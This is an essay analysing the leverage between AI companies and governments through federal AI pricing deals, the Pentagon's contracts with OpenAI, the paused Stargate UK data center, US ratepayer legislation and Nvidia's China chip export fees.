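OpenAI and Anthropic both ended their dollar deals in the fall of 2026 and began charging by usage, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's new deal took effect on October 1 at half its usual token price, with no minimum purchase (GSA, 2026). OpenAI also waived a license fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic followed on October 27 with a 40 percent discount. Google, meanwhile, kept extending its 47-cent offer. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on November 25, gives these terms:

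| Company | Price | Runs until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

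Tillipman was right that the bills would rise. An agency that paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT now pays more when its staff use it more. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites analysts who find such costs hard to predict. The company also sets the list price, so it can raise what an agency pays even under a percentage discount.

She seems to have been too pessimistic about leverage, at least so far. Agencies got large discounts without committing to spend anything, and three competitors' products were still nearly free. An agency that disliked OpenAI's prices could have moved to Gemini for 47 cents. A better test will come in early 2027, when those cheap offers run out too. If Google and xAI then start charging by usage, agencies will no longer have a nearly free alternative.

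GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion. That figure probably compares the promotional prices with the companies' normal prices, but many agencies would never have bought so much at full price. It is therefore better evidence of how much the companies were willing to discount to gain government customers than of how much the government saved.

The giveaway did get people using the products. Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that about 500 federal, state and local government bodies use Claude, and that use by federal civilian agencies has grown roughly twentyfold in a year. Weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February, when Trump told every agency to stop using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services told its employees in the spring to look for alternatives, but by October it had given Anthropic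 a sole-source award, meaning one without competing bids.

But some of Anthropic's own examples suggest that switching may get easier. Utah gave Anthropic's coding tool to 34 developers, and 80 percent of them had it working within half an hour. A developer in another state used Claude to move nearly 900 software functions to a new framework in two days, a job planned to take a month. If AI can rewrite old systems that fast, it can presumably also rewrite the ones that tie an agency to a particular AI company. Security approval and retraining people would still take time.

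Other examples suggest that agencies really do depend on the models. A federal security team used Mythos to find and fix a flaw that human testers had missed a month earlier. The flaw could have let someone take over a critical system. An agency with that experience will be reluctant to give up the model, whatever it thinks of the company.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform shows how quickly dependence on AI can grow when leadership insists on its use. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Emil Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users that December and that 1.5 million people were using the platform by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, it had 1.7 million users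 in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI announced on February 9 that it would join the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal, but ChatGPT and Grok didn't go live there until August 31, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are all cleared for sensitive unclassified data. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude.

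Google therefore had GenAI.mil to itself for more than eight months. There is no public sign that it used this position to get anything in return, although it should have had plenty of leverage if dependence alone were enough. Google may never have tried, and it also knew that two competitors were coming.

A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department wants to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Offering three models helps, because a user who can't get an answer from one can try another. But the new products also encourage people to keep using the same one. Grok users can build reusable "playbooks" that store an office's working methods, and ChatGPT keeps the files and conversations from months-long projects. Unless the department can move that material between products, it could end up with three groups of users who each resist switching.

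### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On February 27, the day the government excluded Anthropic, OpenAI reached a deal to put its models on classified networks. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Altman announced the deal within hours of Anthropic's last statement and that xAI accepted the same terms.

The next day the company published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", meaning anything the law and the department's own safety rules allow. OpenAI says it still rules out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

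The published weapons clause is narrower than the red line. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon drops such a requirement, the clause could weaken. OpenAI says this can't happen because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The clause cites one weapons directive by date, but elsewhere it refers only to "applicable" law, and a court might not read that as the law as it stood in 2026.

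OpenAI relies more on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them on a drone. The company runs its own safety filters and can update them, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms. The cloud rule makes it harder to control a drone with the models but doesn't prevent it, since a drone with a good data link could in principle take orders from a distant model. But the filters are an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, in which the company had no technical way to enforce its restrictions.

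OpenAI, by its own description, can change how its system responds while the military is using it. This makes the Pentagon's stated fear that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation look odd, because the Pentagon accepted more technical control from OpenAI than it had feared from Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that officials cared most about who had the right to decide, and OpenAI had accepted the words "all lawful purposes".

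Many customers objected. Besides the uninstalls and the boycott petition, a protest took place outside the Capitol on March 6. OpenAI had already changed the deal on March 2 to ban deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers (Amodei's main example of lawful surveillance). The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency wouldn't use the models without a new agreement.

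Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he wasn't confident in the language and didn't believe parts of it. Carson isn't a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. But the promise to keep the models away from intelligence agencies would rule out some of the most urgent military work, which is a good reason to wonder how long it will last.

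The terms of an earlier contract are also disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's prototype agreement that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle obtained that version through a lawsuit. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded version of the agreement on February 6. OpenAI says the clause comes from a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon took it out. However, the lawsuit had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the version Biddle obtained was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

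If OpenAI's account is right, it privately refused a Pentagon demand and still kept its business with the department, three weeks before Anthropic publicly lost its own. If the clause was in the signed contract, OpenAI had already agreed to give up some of its power to refuse when it announced its red lines. In either case, Pentagon officials wanted a model that would rarely refuse their requests.

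### Whether OpenAI got a favor in return

No public evidence shows that OpenAI sought or received a policy favor in exchange for the Pentagon deal. The contract itself was valuable, and OpenAI had asked the White House in 2025 for an easier path to federal work. But neither OpenAI's account of the deal nor the contract papers that Biddle obtained mention preemption, safety rules or exports as part of it. Many of those papers are heavily redacted, so the two sides may still have discussed these issues.

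OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. Both requests would have helped its competitors. It also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labeled a supply chain risk, but the Pentagon kept the label.

OpenAI was in a strong position that weekend because the government had just ordered out the supplier it relied on for classified work. Losing OpenAI as well would have been embarrassing and possibly dangerous. The only concession OpenAI visibly got after the exclusion was the use restriction added on March 2. Customers were leaving and the Pentagon says it never planned such surveillance, so officials may have given up little by agreeing. Still, a use restriction is the opposite of what the argument about favors predicts.

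### How much business the government can withdraw

Under the dollar deals, the government paid AI companies so little that a customer's usual threat, to take its money elsewhere, carried little weight. Agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through GSA by May 2026. If each cost a dollar or less, the companies earned about $120 in total.

The Pentagon's awards were larger, at up to $100 million a year each, but still small for companies of this size. Going by the losses Anthropic estimated in court, its agreement was worth at most about 5 percent of its 2026 sales, so the company could afford to lose it.

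Charging by usage will change this. Anthropic estimates that its new discount will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40 percent off the normal price through January 2029, governments would pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion over 27 months, or roughly $670 million a year. That is more than six times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement it lost. The estimate comes from the seller and assumes that agencies' use of Claude will keep growing, but it suggests that civilian agencies will soon have a substantial amount of business they could withdraw.

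Heavier use makes an agency more dependent on the company and, once the agency pays by usage, the company more dependent on the agency. In the worked example, the state stood to lose 40 and the company 10, so the company could claim concessions worth 15. If greater use raised both losses by 20, to 60 and 30, the concessions would still be worth 15. A company that gives its model away while agencies grow used to it gains leverage faster, because only the government's loss rises. The cheap offers from Google and xAI are therefore the ones to watch in early 2027.

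## Energy, data centers and public money

A company can move a planned data center to another country more easily than most agencies can switch models. This gives the company the older kind of structural power that Lindblom described, power over investment.

This leverage is greatest between a project's announcement and the start of construction. Ministers take credit for the jobs at the announcement, when the company has often promised very little. If the company then pauses the project, it loses almost nothing, while the ministers have to explain why the jobs haven't appeared. Once the data center is built and full of chips, the company has much more to lose, because it can't move the grid connection to another country.

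### How Britain announced Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on September 16, 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. OpenAI's partners were Nvidia, which would supply the chips, and Nscale, a young British company that builds data centers. The project was meant to run OpenAI's models in Britain for customers such as public services, banks and security agencies, which may not want their data to leave the country.

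OpenAI committed to almost nothing in Stargate UK. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 processors in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying what someone else's facility produces, so OpenAI was saying that it might rent computing power from Nscale. Nscale's announcement used the same words. OpenAI had also signed a memorandum with the government in July, but its commitments were described as "non-binding", according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

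Eight days later, ministers made it sound much firmer, saying in the UK government's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched* that the first phase "will see up to 8,000 NVIDIA GPUs deployed early next year". An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government promises to help data center builders with power and planning. One of the Stargate UK sites, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, was in the new zone, which the government said would unlock up to £30 billion of investment.

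Hardly any of that sum can be traced to OpenAI, which never disclosed what it would spend in Britain. The investment firm Blackstone had committed £10 billion to another site in the zone, and the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* describes that money as separate from Stargate UK. The other £20 billion was supposed to come from future partners. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later filed a records request about this figure. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), by a blogger who advised on the group's report, gives the department's explanation that it was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply.

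By advertising such a large number, ministers made a pause more embarrassing for themselves. In the terms of the worked example, they raised their own loss from a failed deal without any action by OpenAI.

### Help that came before the pause

On November 13, 2025 the government set out what it would do for builders in the zones, in the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025):

- From April 2027, data centers would get up to £24 off each megawatt-hour of electricity in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East.
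- They would have priority for grid capacity that other projects gave up, and the government could reserve capacity for them.
- Ministers could take planning decisions away from local authorities.
- Two public finance bodies, the National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, would look for projects to co-finance.
- English councils would keep all the growth in business property taxes for 25 years, perhaps £5 million to £10 million a year per site, which gives them a reason to say yes.

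The package included much of what a data center company could want from a government, but OpenAI still paused five months later. It also applied to any qualifying project, so it doesn't look like a favor to OpenAI in particular.

The government says the electricity discount will cost other customers nothing. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south, and managing the surplus is expensive. A data center near the wind farms can use some of the surplus, and the government would pass the savings on to it. But a data center also runs when the wind drops. If ministers overestimate the savings, somebody else will have to pay for the discount. They plan to review the discount in 2030.

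The discount would have been worth very little to Stargate UK. Nscale planned to fit 23,040 advanced Nvidia processors into a 50-megawatt site for Microsoft, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, OpenAI's first 8,000 processors would need about 17 megawatts and the full 31,000 about 67. Even if they ran at full power all year and the discount was the full £14 per megawatt-hour, OpenAI and Nscale would save roughly £2 million a year in the first phase and £8 million at full size. Those savings are tiny compared with the $122 billion funding round OpenAI closed in March 2026.

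### The pause and the price of power

On April 9, 2026, OpenAI said that it was still exploring Stargate UK and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The first processors had been due in the first quarter of that year. OpenAI had little to abandon at Cobalt Park, where Computer Weekly found no construction under way and no planning applications for more data center capacity.

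The complaint about energy is well founded. Industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Grid connections are also hard to get. Requests tripled to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and data centers accounted for an estimated 75 gigawatts of that. A company can build a data center in two years and then wait three to eight years for a connection.

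But British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer on April 21 that energy pricing had not changed since the government announced the zone (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Zones*, 2026). He may have meant the government's pricing policy rather than prices themselves, since Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* mentions rising energy prices, but either way the high cost can't have surprised OpenAI.

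Another company's withdrawal better supports the energy explanation. According to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026), Microsoft pulled out of the £2 billion project in Essex in October, after the date for grid power had slipped to the 2030s. Microsoft has been publicly listed for decades, so it wasn't preparing its accounts for an IPO. However, the problem at Loughton was getting power at all, whereas OpenAI had complained about the price.

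### The copyright dispute

The "regulation" in OpenAI's statement mostly meant copyright. In Britain, as in the United States, developers want to train models on copyrighted work without asking every owner. The British government's preferred plan would have let them use any work unless its owner opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected this, and musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa led a public campaign against it. In late March 2026 the government retreated to an interim position that denied developers open access to copyrighted works. OpenAI announced its pause about two weeks later.

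Copyright is a poor explanation for dropping this project, although the timing is suggestive. OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run its models, and it could train a model in Texas and run it in Newcastle. The Next Web argues that a data center would expose OpenAI to liability by bringing it under British jurisdiction. But the company was hardly avoiding British courts, since it already had offices and millions of users in Britain and had announced in February that London would host its largest research hub outside the United States.

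Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to blame regulation, since the rest of Europe had similar copyright problems. Amanda Brock, who runs the open-source group OpenUK, couldn't tell whether copyright was the reason or "a convenient excuse", but she blamed the government for years of indecision that had hurt developers and artists.

OpenAI may also have wanted the well-publicized pause to remind ministers that British copyright law matters to it for much bigger reasons than one data center. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, suggested that OpenAI might be pressing the government for clearer support. If so, it did this badly, because it didn't name an electricity price or copyright rule that would bring it back. A minister who wanted to give in wouldn't have known what to concede.

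On the linkage test, OpenAI said openly that an investment depended on policy, which most companies don't do. But the condition is so vague that it would be more useful as an excuse for not investing than as a demand for a policy change.

### Was OpenAI just saving money?

Bloomberg Law reported that the pause was part of an effort to rein in spending before OpenAI went public. Companies preparing to go public usually avoid open-ended commitments. The March funding round had valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and analysts expected it to list as early as the end of 2026.

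In March OpenAI had also reorganized the Stargate team to rent more servers from cloud companies and build fewer data centers of its own, according to Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Stargate UK was already a plan to rent. Nscale would have built the data centers and OpenAI would have bought the computing power.

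In March, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle reportedly dropped plans to expand their flagship data center in Abilene, Texas, partly over financing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. Electricity is much cheaper in the United States than in Britain, and British copyright law does not apply to a site in Texas, so OpenAI was cutting back even where neither of its complaints about Britain applied.

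Still, OpenAI didn't cut everything, and construction continued elsewhere in the United States. A company that has to cut projects will look first at places where power costs four times as much. OpenAI most likely wanted to spend less, and Britain was an easy place to start. Copyright probably played little or no part.

### What the British government did next

The government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI. Ministers then played the decision down. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan wrote that investment decisions "are a matter for private companies". Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, pointed to OpenAI's plans for a large permanent office in London, according to Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment* (2026). The Labour MP Clive Lewis accused his own party's government of caring more about announcements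 than delivery.

By September Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and some people now wanted fewer data centers. Burnham refused to back a pause on new ones, according to *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026), even as a report by Verdant estimated that they would create only a quarter of the jobs that the trade association techUK had projected. In November the growth minister called data centers "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

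But in October the government was also considering a "covenant" that would force data centers to invest in the communities around them (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). That would be an odd response if OpenAI's pause had frightened ministers into making concessions.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has restarted Stargate UK, or that it got cheaper power or a copyright exception in return for pausing it. Its threat to invest elsewhere was credible, since it had data centers under way in the United States and a partnership to build one in Norway, where industrial electricity is as cheap as in America. The threat didn't help much because both of OpenAI's complaints were hard for any minister to fix. Cheaper power for everyone would have needed years of investment in the grid or a large subsidy, and a copyright exception would have meant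 another fight with artists such as Elton John.

The pause did hurt Nscale, which had now lost both OpenAI's and Microsoft's business at British sites. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) suggests this might threaten the company's plans to go public. When a British company depends on American customers, the British government can end up defending it over a problem the government didn't cause.

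### Stargate in the United States

As in Britain, the American Stargate began by letting a politician present private investment as a national success. In January 2025 President Trump announced a $500 billion plan for data centers with OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

The American companies did build data centers, though. By the fall of 2025, two of the eight planned in Abilene were running, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*. The full site would use 1.2 gigawatts, about eighteen times as much power as Stargate UK at its largest. The partners planned another 5.5 gigawatts in New Mexico, at a second Texas site and in the Midwest, with Oracle and SoftBank financing the expansion.

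All this makes it harder for OpenAI to threaten to leave. It can decline to build the next site, as it did in Abilene, but it can't move the existing ones. The alternatives abroad also have problems. Power is expensive in Britain and much of Europe, and Iran has threatened OpenAI's planned data center in Abu Dhabi.

In its March 2025 requests to the White House, OpenAI relied mainly on rivalry with China and didn't make that threat. Members of Congress make the same argument about China unprompted. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, told the House that the country could either build enough power or come to depend on China for its digital infrastructure.

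The threat is more credible at the county level. A developer choosing between two counties with similar land and power can easily make them compete for the project. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said taxes from a data center's development in Richland Parish, Louisiana, paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000, according to the Associated Press' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026). A neighboring parish that had turned the project down would have received none of that money.

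The threat to build elsewhere only works on people who want the data center. In late August, 65 percent of Americans surveyed by the University of Massachusetts said they would oppose one in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Trump posted that communities opposed to data centers must want to end up "backwards and poor", but this doesn't seem to have persuaded many opponents.

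Three residents of Effingham County, Georgia, sued over OpenAI's planned $20 billion data center, alleging that officials had advanced the project without enough public scrutiny, according to IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Is Renaming Its AI Data Centres* (2026) reports that around the same time, the company began calling its data centers "compute campuses" and promised measures to ease the strain on electricity networks. The new name suggests that OpenAI lacks a strong bargaining position.

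### Who pays for the grid

Much of the anger is about electricity bills. When a data center needs more power than the local grid can deliver, the utility builds new lines or power plants and recovers the cost through its rates. Suppose it spends $1 billion to serve one data center and divides the cost among all its customers according to how much power they use. If the data center uses 30 percent of the power, everyone else pays $700 million for equipment they didn't need.

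This gets worse if the developer pauses the project, as OpenAI did in Britain, after the utility has built the lines, because the remaining customers could then have to pay the whole billion. A state can prevent this by making the developer pay in advance or sign a long contract. That also weakens the developer's leverage, because walking away would cost it money.

In January 2026 OpenAI promised to pay for the energy infrastructure its Stargate sites need, either by funding grid upgrades or securing its own power. Microsoft had just made a similar commitment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both plans were unclear. The White House then got more than 300 utilities, data center companies and others to join a voluntary "Ratepayer Protection Pledge".

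These promises are concessions by the companies, the opposite of what the argument about favors predicts. They may also be a cheap way to avoid stricter requirements. A company that has promised to pay can argue that legislators don't need to require it, and it keeps some control over what counts as paying.

The House bill of September 2026, which passed 417 to 3, was hardly any stricter. It would write parts of the pledge into a 1978 energy law and tell state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power and transmission they need. Regulators would have a year to start and two years to finish, and could decide to do nothing.

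The version that passed shows how weak the AI industry's position had become. The original bill covered any very large electricity user. Committee members narrowed it to data centers, which exempted steelmakers and other heavy users, and groups representing them, including the American Iron and Steel Institute, dropped their objections. No frontier developer could stop the bill, although it required little.

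Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the House's ratepayer protection bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing, as more of them adopted special rates for very large users (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Allison Clements, a former federal energy commissioner, also expected little direct change from the bill but called it useful as a sign of bipartisan support (Howland, 2026).

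Senate Democrats blocked the bill twice. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico objected on September 17 because he thought it didn't go far enough, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports. On September 30, a vote to take it up got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Only four Democrats voted yes, and two of them were the senators from Georgia, where OpenAI was planning its new site. According to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said data centers should have to cover their costs "by law". Republicans accused the Democrats of denying them a win before the election, and that was probably part of the Democrats' motive.

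Heinrich had introduced a tougher bill over the summer. It would require data centers and other large users to finance the grid infrastructure they need in exchange for reliable transmission service. This is an open trade, and a reasonable one for a wealthy developer tired of waiting for a connection. It would be harder on a smaller company that can't afford to build a power line first.

Democrats are set to control both chambers in January, so a bill closer to Heinrich's has a better chance than it did in September, though Trump could veto it. The companies may come to regret that the weaker bill failed.

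## Export policy for chips and models

AI data centers need advanced chips, and the US government decides which countries can buy most of them. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has intermittently tightened its controls on sales to China to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporting a powerful enough AI chip to China requires a license, which the department can refuse. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid them by shipping directly from the factories in Taiwan that make its chips.

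Companies want different things from export controls because they make money differently. Nvidia sells chips, so it loses revenue when controls close a country to it. A frontier developer buys chips. If its Chinese competitors can't get enough, they may fall behind, and the developer may find chips easier to get. But developers also want to sell their models abroad and sometimes to build there, so a developer can reasonably want strict rules for China and loose ones everywhere else.

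### What Nvidia paid for

Nvidia supplies frontier developers but isn't one itself. Its dealings with President Trump are still the clearest exchange between an AI company and a government since 2023. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits, and stopped its competitor AMD from selling a similar chip there. In July the companies said sales could resume. In early August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly met Trump at the White House and agreed to give the government a share of the revenue, and the Commerce Department began issuing licenses that Friday, according to DW.

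On August 11, Trump said he had wanted 20 percent and Huang had talked him down to 15, as Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) reports. AMD got the same terms. Before the ban, Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in a single quarter, and 15 percent of that would have been $1.1 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

In late 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers in exchange for a larger cut of the sales, 25 percent. Congress dropped proposed limits on such sales from that year's defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told House members on December 1, 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and that Huang had suggested 15. He called the chance to sell in China "a big gift for us",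 according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

This is the kind of conditional trade the linkage test is meant to detect, but the government set the price. Nvidia is about as hard to replace as any company in AI, so under the five premises it should have been receiving favors rather than paying for them. But the government didn't need to buy anything from Nvidia in these talks, and Nvidia could have used its importance only by threatening to stop supplying American customers, which would have wrecked its own business. If the talks had failed, Nvidia would have lost a market that Huang puts at about $100 billion a year, and the government would have forgone a fee it had never collected before.

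The government may also have had its own reason to reopen sales. In July 2025, before Huang agreed to pay anything, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets. China dominates rare earth processing, a market that Akimitsu finds as concentrated as advanced chip packaging. Nvidia may therefore have received its first licenses partly because of China's leverage over the United States, in which case Trump charged the company for sales he had already agreed with China to allow.

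People in both parties' foreign policy circles criticized the deal. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told the Associated Press that risking national security for revenue amounts to cutting the defense budget. They have a good point, because a fee doesn't make a chip less useful to a Chinese military laboratory. Nvidia replies that China should depend on American hardware, which is a reason to allow the sales but not to charge for them.

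### The legal objections

The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* reports that in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a fee on cargo leaving American ports because it looked too much like a tax, even though Congress had approved it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also prohibits the government from charging for a license application. A Commerce Department official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses didn't list the 15 percent as a condition, which might have been a way around that ban. Lawfare objects more broadly that only Congress can impose taxes, whatever the president calls them.

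CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out that many of the chips go straight from Taiwan to China, so they aren't exported from any American state, which partly answers the constitutional objection.

For the H200, the administration switched to a 25 percent import tariff, which it collects when the chips enter the United States for a "security review" on their way from Taiwan to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging license fees.

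An import tariff has a better basis in statute than an export fee, but routing chips through the United States creates new problems. It's hard to see how importing a chip can threaten national security if the chip is only passing through. A chip shipped to China from American soil is also presumably exported from a state, so the argument about Taiwan no longer helps. Nvidia is the obvious company to challenge the charge in court, but it has little reason to, since winning might bring back the ban.

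### Few chips reached China

From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which released the license records in November, pointed out that the Pentagon has designated both Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies.

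In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was the obstacle. It allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licenses, but most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

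According to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter it reported in November and then stopped shipping them. That was about 2 percent of the quarter's revenue, which Nvidia puts at $115.8 billion, and the US government's share would have been at most $600 million. The Chinese government could mostly block the sales Trump had allowed in return for that share. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

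A day before Nvidia announced the halt, the Commerce Department filed a stricter rule, which took effect on November 19. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries. Exporters now need a license to supply any data center that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H200s provide. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue next year. Nvidia expects other customers to make up for the lost sales. Still, although its chief executive had bargained with the president in person, the company stood to lose far more from this one rule than it had gained from the licenses.

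The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, though the bureau normally writes its own rules. Huang may have had a good relationship with Trump but little influence over the other officials who make export policy.

Huang told the House members in December that Nvidia would pay the same 25 percent on its newer Blackwell chips if the government asked. Trump said that week he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia.

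### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Anthropic has asked for export controls on chips, and the security argument for them is strong in principle. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count and withhold them much more easily than research ideas, and nobody can train a frontier model without a great many chips. Anthropic also has direct experience of the threat. In November 2025 it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organizations. But that attack is poor evidence for chip controls in particular, because the hackers used an American model.

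Anthropic also gains commercially if Chinese developers are short of chips, since some of them give away models that compete with Claude. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to them would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Either security concerns or competitive ones could therefore explain its support for such a ban.

Anthropic's response to restrictions that hurt it would distinguish the two motives better. For example, the government might propose to limit where American developers could build data centers, or to require licenses for selling the most capable models abroad. A company that wanted chip controls for security reasons should at least take those proposals seriously, and explain any objection in terms of security. It would look worse if Anthropic asked for stricter rules in countries where its competitors were building than in those where it wanted to build.

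OpenAI has wanted more openness toward friendly countries, but its March 2025 submission asked only to loosen the Biden administration's three-tier system. Two months later, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the tiers. This gave OpenAI more freedom than it had requested, but the change applied equally to every other company that wanted to sell or use chips abroad, and nothing suggests that the government made it because it needed OpenAI's models.

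OpenAI plans a data center in Abu Dhabi. The security case for building there is that a country with access to American technology has less reason to turn to China. The risk is that a foreign government would have physical control of the site, and could let others use the chips or pressure OpenAI once the company had invested. Cheaper power and new customers would appeal to OpenAI whether or not the project made Americans safer.

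It would help to know who decides which customers can use the computing power, whether American inspectors can visit, and what happens to the chips if relations go bad. OpenAI's willingness to accept expensive safeguards would be better evidence of its motives than a speech about democratic AI. If it would not still choose Abu Dhabi when it could get the same power at the same price in Texas, the project is mainly commercial, though it might be good for American security anyway.

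The November rule restores license requirements for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI therefore needs the US government's goodwill to fill a data center there with chips, which makes it harder for the company to refuse the government's other requests.

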